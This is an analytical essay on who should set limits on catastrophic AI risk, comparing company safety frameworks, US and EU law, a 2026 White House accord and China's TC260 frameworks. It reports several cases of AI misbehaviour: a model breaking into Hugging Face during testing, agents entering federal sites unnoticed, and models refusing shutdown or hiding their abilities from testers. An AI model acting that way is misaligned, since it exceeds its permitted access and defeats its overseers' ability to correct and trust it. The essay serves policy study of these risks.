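# The democratic legitimacy of AI safety rules written by companies and by China's party-state

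## Who writes the rules on catastrophic AI risk, and what legitimacy means

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system causes or enables mass death, vast economic damage or a lasting loss of human control. For example, a model might help a small group build a biological weapon, or escape its developer's control and attack critical infrastructure. No developer has shown how to eliminate this risk, so someone has to decide how much of it is acceptable.

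AI companies and China's party-state currently write most of the rules on catastrophic AI risk. The companies that build the most capable ("frontier") models, such as OpenAI and xAI, publish limits for themselves. In China, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, drafts the main texts on AI safety. It does so under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator for internet content and AI services. Both bodies belong to the party-state, in which the Communist Party directs the institutions of the state. Legislators elsewhere have started to step in, but the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management was still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to turn it into law.

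The dispute over this arrangement is about standing, a recognised claim to make a decision or take part in it. An executive in San Francisco, an official in Beijing and a farmer in Kenya would all suffer from a pandemic that an AI system helped to start, but the farmer has no part in setting limits on such systems.

### Measuring a risk and accepting it

An actor's risk tolerance is the most risk it will accept, ideally stated as a probability of a harm of given severity. Suppose that an AI system carries a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of an event that kills 100,000 people. Its expected toll is the probability multiplied by the deaths:

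0.001 × 100,000 = 100 deaths a year

A large country might accept 100 deaths a year from ladder falls without much debate. An AI system with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing everyone in a city of 100,000, and no other deaths, would have the same expected toll, but a person can still reasonably accept the ladders and refuse the system. The chance of at least one such event in fifty years is about 5%. Hospitals, courts and neighbours are still there after a fall from a ladder, but they may not be after the loss of a city. People also climb ladders by choice and mostly for their own benefit, and manufacturers learn something from each accident.

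One way to compare the two risks is to raise the number of deaths in each event to a power *a*, then multiply by how often the event happens. If *a* is 1, every death counts the same however many occur together, and both risks score 100. If *a* is 1.2, the ladders still score 100 (a hundred events with one death each), but the AI system scores 0.001 × 100,000^1.2, or 1,000, which makes it ten times as bad. No laboratory test can reveal the right value of *a*. People can defend a value of 1 on the grounds that each victim matters equally, whoever else dies that day, or a higher value on the grounds that the larger disaster also ruins institutions. Benefits matter too, since a system that saved a thousand lives a year might be worth a risk that a system for making advertisements would not.

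Estimating the 1 in 1,000 risk therefore takes expertise, but accepting it on behalf of other people takes authority. A virologist may know better than anyone how much a model helps a would-be poisoner, but that gives her no special claim to decide what everyone else must live with. AI companies make this distinction in their own procedures. xAI's current safety policy (2026) lists estimating a risk's probability and severity as one step and a "risk acceptance determination" as another. Bengio and colleagues, whose expert panel included nominees from more than 30 countries, including China, assessed only the evidence and made no policy recommendations.

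Measuring a risk and deciding whether to accept it are harder to separate in practice than on paper. Measurement involves choosing which harms to count, how large a safety margin to leave, and who bears the burden of proof when the tests are inconclusive. OpenAI, for example, has treated some models as having crossed a danger threshold because it could not rule the possibility out. That is a cautious choice, and another company could choose differently given the same test results. The rougher the estimates are, the more the people making them are also deciding how much risk to accept.

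### Company safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk from its most advanced models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They consider a framework complete if the company identifies possible harms, sets the maximum risk it will accept, commits to safeguards that keep risk below that level, and names the decision-makers and those who check them. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They calculated that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%.

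The core of a framework is usually an if-then rule, in which the company picks a capability it can test for and promises particular safeguards once a model has it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels. A "High" model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, for instance by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and OpenAI promises not to release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A "Critical" model opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent, and OpenAI requires safeguards even during development.

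Companies prefer thresholds of this kind because they can check models against them. Participants in a workshop described in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, said that a threshold is useful when somebody can assess a model against it. Still, the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, treats setting thresholds as a decision about what is acceptable. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* lists setting concrete standards for acceptable levels of risk among the purposes of thresholds.

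Each capability threshold reflects a view of which harms are bad enough to count, and OpenAI and xAI have at times published figures for this. OpenAI has one set in its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, and another in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. xAI set one threshold for harm in August 2025 (xAI, 2025) and replaced it four months later with the definition in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI transparency (xAI, 2025).

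| Document | Deaths or injuries | Financial damage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion |
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths | Over $1 billion |
| xAI, December 2025 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Over $1 billion |
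| xAI, June 2026 | No figure | No figure |

A terrorist cyberattack on a power grid that killed 500 people and cost $20 billion would have counted as catastrophic under xAI's August 2025 threshold, but not as severe harm under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says it set the bar high so that the gravest risks receive proportionate attention, and that its other safeguards deal with smaller harms. That is a sensible way to organise a safety team, but it is also a judgement about how many deaths should trigger the strictest procedure, which can't be settled by the science of AI. The monetary thresholds in OpenAI's own two documents differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

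All of these figures describe severity, but a risk tolerance also needs a probability. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies less than 25% for defining a risk tolerance, and found that companies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. They point out that a company's choice of safeguards implies a tolerance even if the company never states one. An unstated tolerance is hard for outsiders to examine. xAI came closer than most to giving a number in 2025, when it published "risk acceptance criteria" for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. These test scores don't show how likely a mass-casualty attack is. Under the June 2026 version, xAI will proceed only if the risks "are determined to be acceptable",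 a decision it makes itself.

OpenAI has since had to apply its own thresholds. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the company announced it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the framework's critical thresholds. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused about two weeks of training and thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the company's Astra model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI had written the threshold, tested its own model against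 it and announced the result, and it was revising the framework. It deserves some credit for announcing an unflattering result. But under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's leadership decides what happens next and can approve or reject the advice of an internal safety group, while a board committee monitors the process.

Company rules on catastrophic risk raise a question of legitimacy because the company does not bear the consequences alone. A company that decides how much risk of a pandemic to run is deciding for people who never bought its product. Legislators in California and the EU also now build legal duties around the frameworks that companies write. These effects matter even though OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as a guide for planning its own actions, and a firm does not normally need anyone's permission to write an internal policy.

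### The Seoul commitments

Most of these frameworks go back to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul hosted by the United Kingdom and South Korea. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai among them, and by February 2025 the government had added more names to its page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each signatory promised to publish thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The strictness of the pledge depends on these thresholds, which the companies set themselves.

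The full text of the commitments is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI policy documents. Under Paragraph II, companies should set their thresholds "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", and should explain how they decided on them. The commitments do not define "trusted actors", and "as appropriate" leaves even the home government's role to discretion. A home government is that of the country where the company has its headquarters, so any other government whose citizens face the risk has no role under the clause unless a company chooses to trust it. The UK government wrote in its press release that companies "will" take such input, which is firmer than the "should" in the text.

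In paragraph VIII, the signatories agree to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. A company could comply by saying that the public takes no part. The commitments give outsiders a claim to an explanation, and governments a qualified claim to be heard, but they give no one outside the company a vote.

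Governments did assert a larger role at the same summit. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without safeguards. Under that approach, a company's own threshold would apply only until states agreed on theirs.

### China's measures, standards and frameworks

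Chinese texts on AI safety differ in legal force. Measures that the CAC issues, such as the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, bind the companies they cover, while national standards marked GB/T are recommendations. The difference is smaller in practice. China Briefing, a publication of the consultancy Dezan Shira & Associates, explains that regulators frequently use GB/T standards to judge whether a company has complied with binding law, and that state-owned enterprises may ask for conformity in their tenders before any law requires it. A company that departs from a recommended standard may therefore face questions from its regulator even if it has broken no rule.

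TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework is a third type of text, broader than a standard but with less legal force. TC260 published version 1.0 in 2024, 2.0 in September 2025 and 3.0 in September 2026. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) describe version 2.0 as non-binding guidance and compare it with the voluntary risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but they add that China's system is likely to turn such guidance into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster. Four months after publishing version 1.0, TC260 had drafted a plan for the standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect by the following autumn.

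Many organisations help write the frameworks, within limits that the party-state sets. Sheehan and Singer found that the acknowledgements of version 2.0 included government-linked technical bodies, universities, research laboratories and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states that the committee organised specialist institutions, research institutes and firms to prepare the text under CAC guidance, and that the aim was to build consensus on how to prevent and govern AI risks. So company engineers help write the Chinese rules too, although a state regulator supervises the drafting.

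In Version 3.0, TC260 warns that AI's capacity to improve itself may take the technology beyond human prediction and control, and it describes models that refused to shut down or hid their abilities from testers. It calls for timely action against risks to the public's lawful rights, national security and human survival. But it leaves open how much catastrophic risk is tolerable, and speaks of studying norms on which a consensus might form. It also calls promoting AI innovation the first priority and preventing risk the starting point and aim of governance. Those statements involve weighing innovation against safety, a judgment that expertise in cybersecurity or virology does not settle.

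The nearest Chinese counterpart to a company's severity line is a system of five grades. It first appeared in version 2.0, where, as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* records, the grade depends on where people use an AI system, how intelligent it is and how widely it is in use. Ten days after publishing that version, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on the subject. On 15 July 2026 it released the draft for comment. According to China Briefing, developers and operators would first classify an AI application by its setting, its task and its capabilities. They would then grade it by combining the probability of a risk with the severity of its impact, and the highest applicable grade would prevail. The levels are:

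1. low
2. general
3. relatively serious
4. major
5. extraordinarily major

TC260's draft grades risk by combining probability with severity, the form that Stelling and colleagues want a risk tolerance to take and rarely find in company frameworks. But a grade does not set a tolerance, because ranking an application as "major" does not determine whether anyone may run it, or on what conditions. China Briefing expects that heavier duties of filing, assessment or licensing could later attach to the upper grades, and a regulator would then decide which risks to accept. The draft also grades applications, such as a system for hospitals or banks, whereas OpenAI and xAI write their thresholds for the underlying models.

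### Legitimacy

Whether any of these bodies ought to write the rules is a question about legitimacy. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane's *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006) distinguishes two senses of the word. An institution is legitimate in the normative sense when it has the right to rule, which includes making rules for others and penalizing disobedience. It is legitimate in the sociological sense when people widely believe that it has that right. A poll in which most Chinese respondents trusted the Cyberspace Administration of China, or most Americans distrusted AI companies, would be evidence about sociological legitimacy. It would not settle the normative question, because people can trust an institution that has no right to rule them, or resent one that does.

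Buchanan and Keohane had in mind bodies like the World Trade Organization, which no world electorate has chosen. They asked that such bodies meet a minimum standard of moral decency, provide benefits that feasible alternatives could not match, and follow their own professed goals and procedures. They also wanted democratic states to keep consenting to these bodies, and outsiders to have enough information to challenge what they do, but they did not insist that the bodies themselves be democracies. This standard suits AI better than a simple demand for elections would, because a catastrophe could cross every border and no electorate covers everyone at risk.

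Legitimacy can also be classified by its source. In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy from output legitimacy. A decision has input legitimacy when the people it governs have a say and it reflects what they want, and output legitimacy when it solves their problems well. Writing about the European Union in 2013, Vivien Schmidt added "throughput" legitimacy, also called process legitimacy, for what happens between the two. It depends on how fairly and openly an institution reaches its decisions, and on its accountability, the duty to explain a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences.

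Input legitimacy would require that the people exposed to the 1-in-1,000 risk, or representatives they chose, help set that limit. Process legitimacy would require whoever set the limit to publish their reasoning, answer objections and face someone with the power to sanction them. Output legitimacy would depend on whether the limit kept people safe without giving up too many benefits. Schmidt argued that input and output legitimacy can partly make up for each other, because voters forgive poor results from a government they chose, and people put up with rulers they did not choose if life improves. In her view, however, a fair process cannot rescue a decision that nobody wanted and that turned out badly, while a corrupt or secretive process can spoil an otherwise sound decision.

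Output legitimacy is harder to establish for catastrophic risk than for, say, road safety, because catastrophes are too rare to show whether the rules work. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the probability of ten years without one is 99%. If the yearly chance is 1 in 100, that probability is still about 90%. A decade without a catastrophe is therefore weak evidence that a rule-maker set the limit well, and a rule-maker that claims authority based on results is largely asking people to trust a forecast.

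## The case for letting companies set the limits

Defenders of letting companies write the rules can predict good results, but they also have other arguments. They point to what developers know, a firm's freedom to restrain itself, laws that let firms set the level of risk, and the candour of executives who admit they are making a trade-off. Each argument supports a different amount of authority, and none depends on the others.

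### Knowledge and speed

Developers are usually the first to test a new model and learn what it can do. A legislature that set a limit by statute would be working from older information and would need another vote to correct the limit. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy analyst Dean Ball (2025) argued that this gap is unusually wide for AI. By his figures, algorithms were becoming about 400% more efficient each year while computing also got cheaper, so a capability that only a rich laboratory could afford would cost roughly a tenth as much a year later.

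Rules written for one generation of models can also fail to cover the next. Ball gives the example of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps. Lawmakers had tried to identify the most advanced models with fixed thresholds, such as the amount of computation used in training. Many of those thresholds would have excluded the first reasoning models, even though these were plainly among the most advanced.

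Ball does not conclude that governments should leave companies alone. He proposes a system of private overseers, which would work as follows:

1. A legislature passes a statute that allows the government to authorise private oversight bodies, as many as it sees fit.
2. Each body chooses its own technical standards and ways of checking them, so that different approaches compete.
3. A developer decides whether to sign up with one of these bodies, which then checks that the developer meets a heightened standard of care.
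4. A developer that passes gains protection from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when a customer misuses its model.

Suppose a criminal uses a certified developer's model to write software that shuts down a hospital. The hospital could still sue the criminal, but the developer would have a shield against the hospital's claim for damages. An uncertified developer would face the lawsuit under ordinary law. Ball limits the shield to misuse by users, so it might not cover a model that broke into the hospital's systems without anyone asking it to.

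Overseers that compete for customers may try to win them by being lenient. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this "race to the bottom", and he would have the government supervise the overseers it authorises.

The main objection to the argument from knowledge is that knowing most about a risk does not entitle a company to accept it for other people. Developers are also not always the first to know about a problem. In September 2026 OpenAI admitted that some of its agents had got into federal government sites at the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, a few months earlier. Görgen recounts in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026) that researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions, which OpenAI had not noticed. Company rules also become outdated quickly. OpenAI announced that it was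 rewriting its Preparedness Framework only sixteen months after publishing it.

A supporter of Ball's scheme can accept all of this. Private overseers would exist partly to catch what a company misses, and OpenAI could at least start rewriting its rules without waiting for a vote. Congress has been slower. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress and "elusive" consensus had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by a House task force on AI.

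Some government experts also prefer to work through industry for now. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks. The institute hoped to contribute to best practice that could later inform formal standards, and was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. But the institute is a government body with three years' experience of testing frontier models, which shows that governments can hire this expertise too.

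The argument is strong for tests and safeguards, which people close to the models have to keep revising. It is much weaker for the level of acceptable risk, which need not change whenever the technology does. A society that refuses to accept a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of losing a city has no reason to accept it because of a new training method. Ball's overseers would also get their authority from a statute, whereas no company had statutory authority when it wrote its first safety framework.

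### Liberty

A company needs nobody's permission to be more careful than the law requires. A developer may decline to release a legal model, just as a pharmacist may decline to stock a legal drug. If they had to win a vote first, they would show less restraint.

This freedom came under pressure in September 2026, when Trump warned the leading developers that slowing down could bring the state's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" to bear on them, according to *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026). A company that believes its next model is dangerous should be free to hold it back, even if an elected president objects. People who want more democratic control of AI also have reason to defend that freedom, because a government that can forbid companies from holding back models removes one of the few protections now in place.

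However, a limit on risk also permits the risk that falls within it. OpenAI's framework, for example, lets the company release a "High" model once its own leadership is satisfied with the safeguards. The model might help someone attack a power grid, and the people who depend on that grid, unlike OpenAI's customers, have not even agreed to the company's terms of service. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, quoted by Duball, described developers as making unsafe decisions "whose costs are borne by the American people".

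Defenders of the frameworks can reply that companies are allowed to release risky models because no law forbids it. A rival with no framework can legally release the same model without safeguards, so abolishing the frameworks would expose the public to more risk. The limits a company sets for itself are therefore worth having, even if it has no right to impose the risk that remains.

That reply is right about the value of frameworks, but it leaves open whether the law should also set limits. Ball, who does not favor heavy regulation, grants that free societies have a legitimate interest in constraining catastrophic misuse of new technologies. He cites John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, which argues that a person's liberty ends at harm to others.

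In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick accepted that a society cannot forbid every act that might hurt someone, since nobody could then drive a car. He gave much weight to whether people who impose risks can compensate their victims. A company could rarely do so after a catastrophe. The US Department of Transportation values a life at roughly $13 million in its cost-benefit analysis, so 100,000 deaths would come to $1.3 trillion. Few companies are worth that much, and one that had just caused such a disaster would probably be worth little. Ball's shield against lawsuits would make compensation even less likely, because victims of misuse would lose a claim against the developer in return for the developer taking greater care beforehand.

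The liberty argument therefore justifies a company in doing less than the law allows, but does not give it the right to decide what the law should allow.

### Delegation by elected legislators

Legislators in California and the EU have already considered what the law should allow, and they mostly left developers to decide how much risk is acceptable. A legislature with the authority to set a limit can presumably ask someone else to set it.

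California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, places its main duties on frontier model developers with annual revenue above $500 million. To count under the law, a single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, a threshold xAI later borrowed. The harm must also arise in one of several ways, including expert-level help with a biological or other mass-casualty weapon, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and a model's escape from its developer's control. The developer must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. The penalty for a violation can reach $1 million.

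SB 53 lets the developer choose the capability thresholds, the safeguards and how low the remaining risk of such an incident must be before it releases a model. The law sets no maximum risk, so a company could comply by publishing a lax framework and following it.

The EU's approach has two layers. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and mitigate "systemic risks", and the Code of Practice of July 2025 offers them a voluntary way of showing that they do. Signatories must examine four risks:

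- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

For each of them, a signatory defines measurable tiers of risk, allows a safety margin and explains how it will decide whether the risk is acceptable. It goes ahead only if it determines that the risk is acceptable. xAI's 2026 policy repeats this condition almost word for word. Unlike California, the EU requires the company to justify its criteria to a regulator, the European Commission's AI Office. But the company still proposes the criteria, and the Code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe.

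California's elected officials chose to let companies set the limits, and that choice was partly Governor Newsom's. In 2024 the state legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Newsom vetoed it and signed the more permissive SB 53 a year later.

A critic can object that some decisions are too important to hand to an interested party. The US Supreme Court took this view in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), striking down a law that let large coal producers help set wages and hours for their competitors. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the power went to private people whose interests might conflict with those of the businesses they regulated. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court accepted a revised scheme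 in which producers proposed minimum prices and a public commission approved or changed them.

Unlike the first coal law, SB 53 has each developer write rules only for itself. California can also reclaim the decision by amending the statute, and it may be wise to collect incident reports for a few years before setting a threshold. This is a reasonable defence of a temporary arrangement, but it doesn't quite answer the critic. A developer that sets its own threshold doesn't bind its competitors, but it does decide how much danger its neighbours will live with, which puts those neighbours in much the same position as the coal producers' competitors. California and the EU also can't delegate authority over people in Kenya, whom neither represents, though the same problem would arise if California's legislators set the limit themselves.

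### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The federal government has taken a different route. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary commitment. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies should establish:

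1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all of them

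Under the first layer, companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. This is the closest the accord comes to limiting what a model may do. Otherwise, the signatories decide what their controls must achieve, and they agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

The best argument that the accord carries public authority is that Trump signed it. American voters elected him, and he answers to a far larger electorate than California's legislators do. Supporters of self-regulation also welcomed the accord. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, called it "in many ways a positive step", though one that left questions open.

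But the accord does not have the authority of a statute, because a president cannot make law by signing a pledge and Congress has not voted on this one. Duball describes it as a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked over. That deadlock is not a decision to leave the matter to companies. The accord also delegates no authority to the signatories, who were already free to write their own controls. California's SB 53 makes a company's published framework a duty to the state, whereas the accord creates no regulatory requirements. Trump described it as "morally binding".

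The difference is clearest after something goes wrong. Görgen points out that the auditors' reports go to the company's own board, and that the accord names no public authority to receive them or impose sanctions. Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that break the agreement but did not say what they would be. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump also suggested a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, but he did not define its powers.

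Supporters can answer that a voluntary pledge may become binding over time. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that a federal task force began work in October and told companies to report incidents. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. The companies are to hire external auditors by 31 December, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's view that the meeting "adds heft" to an accord that remains nonbinding.

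The accord's influence comes from officials' discretion rather than legal authority. Austin reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, attended the signing and revealed the next morning that his agency was already investigating several of the signatories. Days later Trump appointed him to the task force. Austin argues that the accord works like a soft waiver of antitrust law, because it gives the companies' safety meetings a federal endorsement while the administration can still threaten enforcement against any coordination it dislikes, such as a slowdown. A statute would bind the administration as well as the companies, and everyone could read in advance what it allowed.

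### Openness about the trade-off

Few executives admit that their safety rules trade harm against benefit. After the signing, Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, told reporters, "There's no conflict between innovation, technology and safety." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took nearly the opposite view a few days later. When *Politico* asked him how OpenAI's approach to strict guardrails differed from Anthropic's, he said the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's agency.

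Altman's position is more defensible than it may sound. Societies accept thousands of road deaths a year in order to have cars, and a rule against any harm from AI would effectively ban it. Overly strict limits also harm people, such as a patient whose doctor can't get a useful answer about a dangerous drug. Altman also made the company's values public so that people can dispute them, and admitting a trade-off gives an executive more process legitimacy than denying it.

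Austin replied that "nobody elected Altman to make that choice", and that most people would refuse the trade if asked. Austin cites one poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and another in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation. These figures are good evidence that Americans want someone other than the companies to set standards. They are weaker evidence that Americans would refuse the trade, because neither question specified how many bad things would happen or what people would get in return.

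Altman could correctly respond that nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive to make the stricter choice, and no company's limit, strict or lax, has an electoral mandate. But someone turned away by an overly cautious company can often try another provider, while someone killed in an attack that an overly permissive company's model made possible had no such option.

The remark is also vague about the size of the risk, which matters most here. "Some bad things" could mean a rise in online fraud or a pandemic. If Altman had said that OpenAI would accept a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of contributing to 100,000 deaths, people could have compared that with the risks they accept from dams or nuclear power stations. His admission that there is a trade-off still gives the public a reason to ask how much risk OpenAI would accept.

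### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

OpenAI's plans would move some of these decisions away from any single chief executive. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. The Straits Times (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* that OpenAI had confirmed on 15 September that it was developing the idea with the other two companies.

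Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan (2026), *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers are still undefined. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, which first reported the plan, gave a launch target of late 2026 or early 2027. By early December 2026, there was no sign that the body had opened.

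The companies' model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates US brokerage firms. The law generally requires firms that sell securities to the public to join. FINRA writes rules for its members and disciplines those who break them, but a public regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), must approve most of its rules, can change them, and hears appeals against its penalties. Austin argues that self-regulation works here only because the SEC oversees FINRA, and that the Standards Authority would have no equivalent oversight.

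Without such a regulator, the plan resembles the coal law that the Supreme Court rejected more than the one it accepted, because companies would propose the standards and no public commission would approve or change them. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" and wrote that the dispute over guardrails "is over who writes them".

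The companies can fairly say that they first wanted federal oversight. Stan reports that their plan for a federally overseen body stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Altman then told employees that the companies would have to build the body themselves. A shared standard with outside auditors may well be safer than separate company policies. But it would still replace one unelected executive's judgement with that of several, and the government's refusal to supervise the companies does not give them the authority that supervision would have provided.

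### What the companies ask of governments

Most of the largest developers do not, in fact, ask to be left to set the limits alone. Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, compared the main policy statements of five companies. Their proposals for the period before a model's release differ widely:

| Company | Who would check a model | Could that body stop a release? |
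|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A new agency with power to test frontier models | Yes, if the model posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm |
| Microsoft (2023 proposal) | A new regulator that licenses models | Yes, by refusing a licence |
| Google | The developer, which would certify itself to an industry-funded body under government supervision | No discretionary power to block |
| OpenAI | An expanded Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the existing federal testing body | OpenAI does not address this |
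| Meta | Nobody at the point of release, though the government would get partly trained models and company staff during training | No |

Meta comes closest to claiming final authority. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, makes a version of the argument from speed when he argues that the United States could lose its lead if a release is delayed "even by a month". Google's proposal would add the government supervision that the Standards Authority lacks, but the developer would still certify its own model.

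Anthropic and Microsoft would let a public body overrule them. A company risks little by asking for this while Congress is deadlocked, although Anthropic has gone beyond a general appeal and taken suggestions for a bill to the Senate's majority leader. Such requests also weaken the case for letting companies write the rules, because a company that asks for a regulator with the power to block its models has given up the claim that its own judgement should be final. It can still defend its framework as the best arrangement available until that regulator exists.

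## The case for letting China's party-state set the limits

China already has a regulator that can keep an AI service off the market. Chinese officials and sympathetic scholars defend the state's authority over AI partly by arguing that companies represent their owners and can bind only themselves. They also say that China has its own form of democracy and that its people trust the government. Even if all of this were true, it might not give the party-state the right to decide how much catastrophic risk people must live with.

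### A mandate from the whole population

A company's directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must also weigh the public interest, but under Delaware law only shareholders can sue them for failing to do so. A woman in Chengdu who loses electricity after an AI-assisted cyberattack has no say in either company, but her government is responsible for the grid and the hospitals, and for the rescue if they fail. *Chinese people enjoy extensive, tangible democratic rights*, China Daily's summary of a government white paper, says that state power in China "serves the people, rather than capital".

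This argument is strongest when applied to foreign companies. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Chinese citizens had no say in building those models, and neither Congress nor California's legislature represents them. If anyone can object on their behalf, it is presumably their own government.

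In Framework 3.0, TC260 makes a related complaint about closed models, whose developers keep the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) private. It argues that the vendor alone designs the safety mechanism and that the rules are opaque. It adds that outsiders can hardly audit the mechanism, users cannot adjust it, and it distinguishes poorly between situations. TC260 also faults open models because anyone who downloads one may be able to remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot repair every copy.

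The criticism of closed models is largely fair. It concerns process legitimacy, although TC260 lists it among technical risks and does not conclude that vendors have no right to write rules. The criticism also suits China, whose leading developers have released many of their models openly. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China sees the popularity of those models as a chance for China to make other countries dependent on its technology.

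TC260's Framework 3.0 gives no maximum level of catastrophic risk, so outsiders can't examine the state's judgement on that point any more easily than a vendor's. The argument from mandate also uses "answering for" people in two senses. The party-state is responsible for what happens to the woman in Chengdu, but that doesn't mean she can hold it to account.

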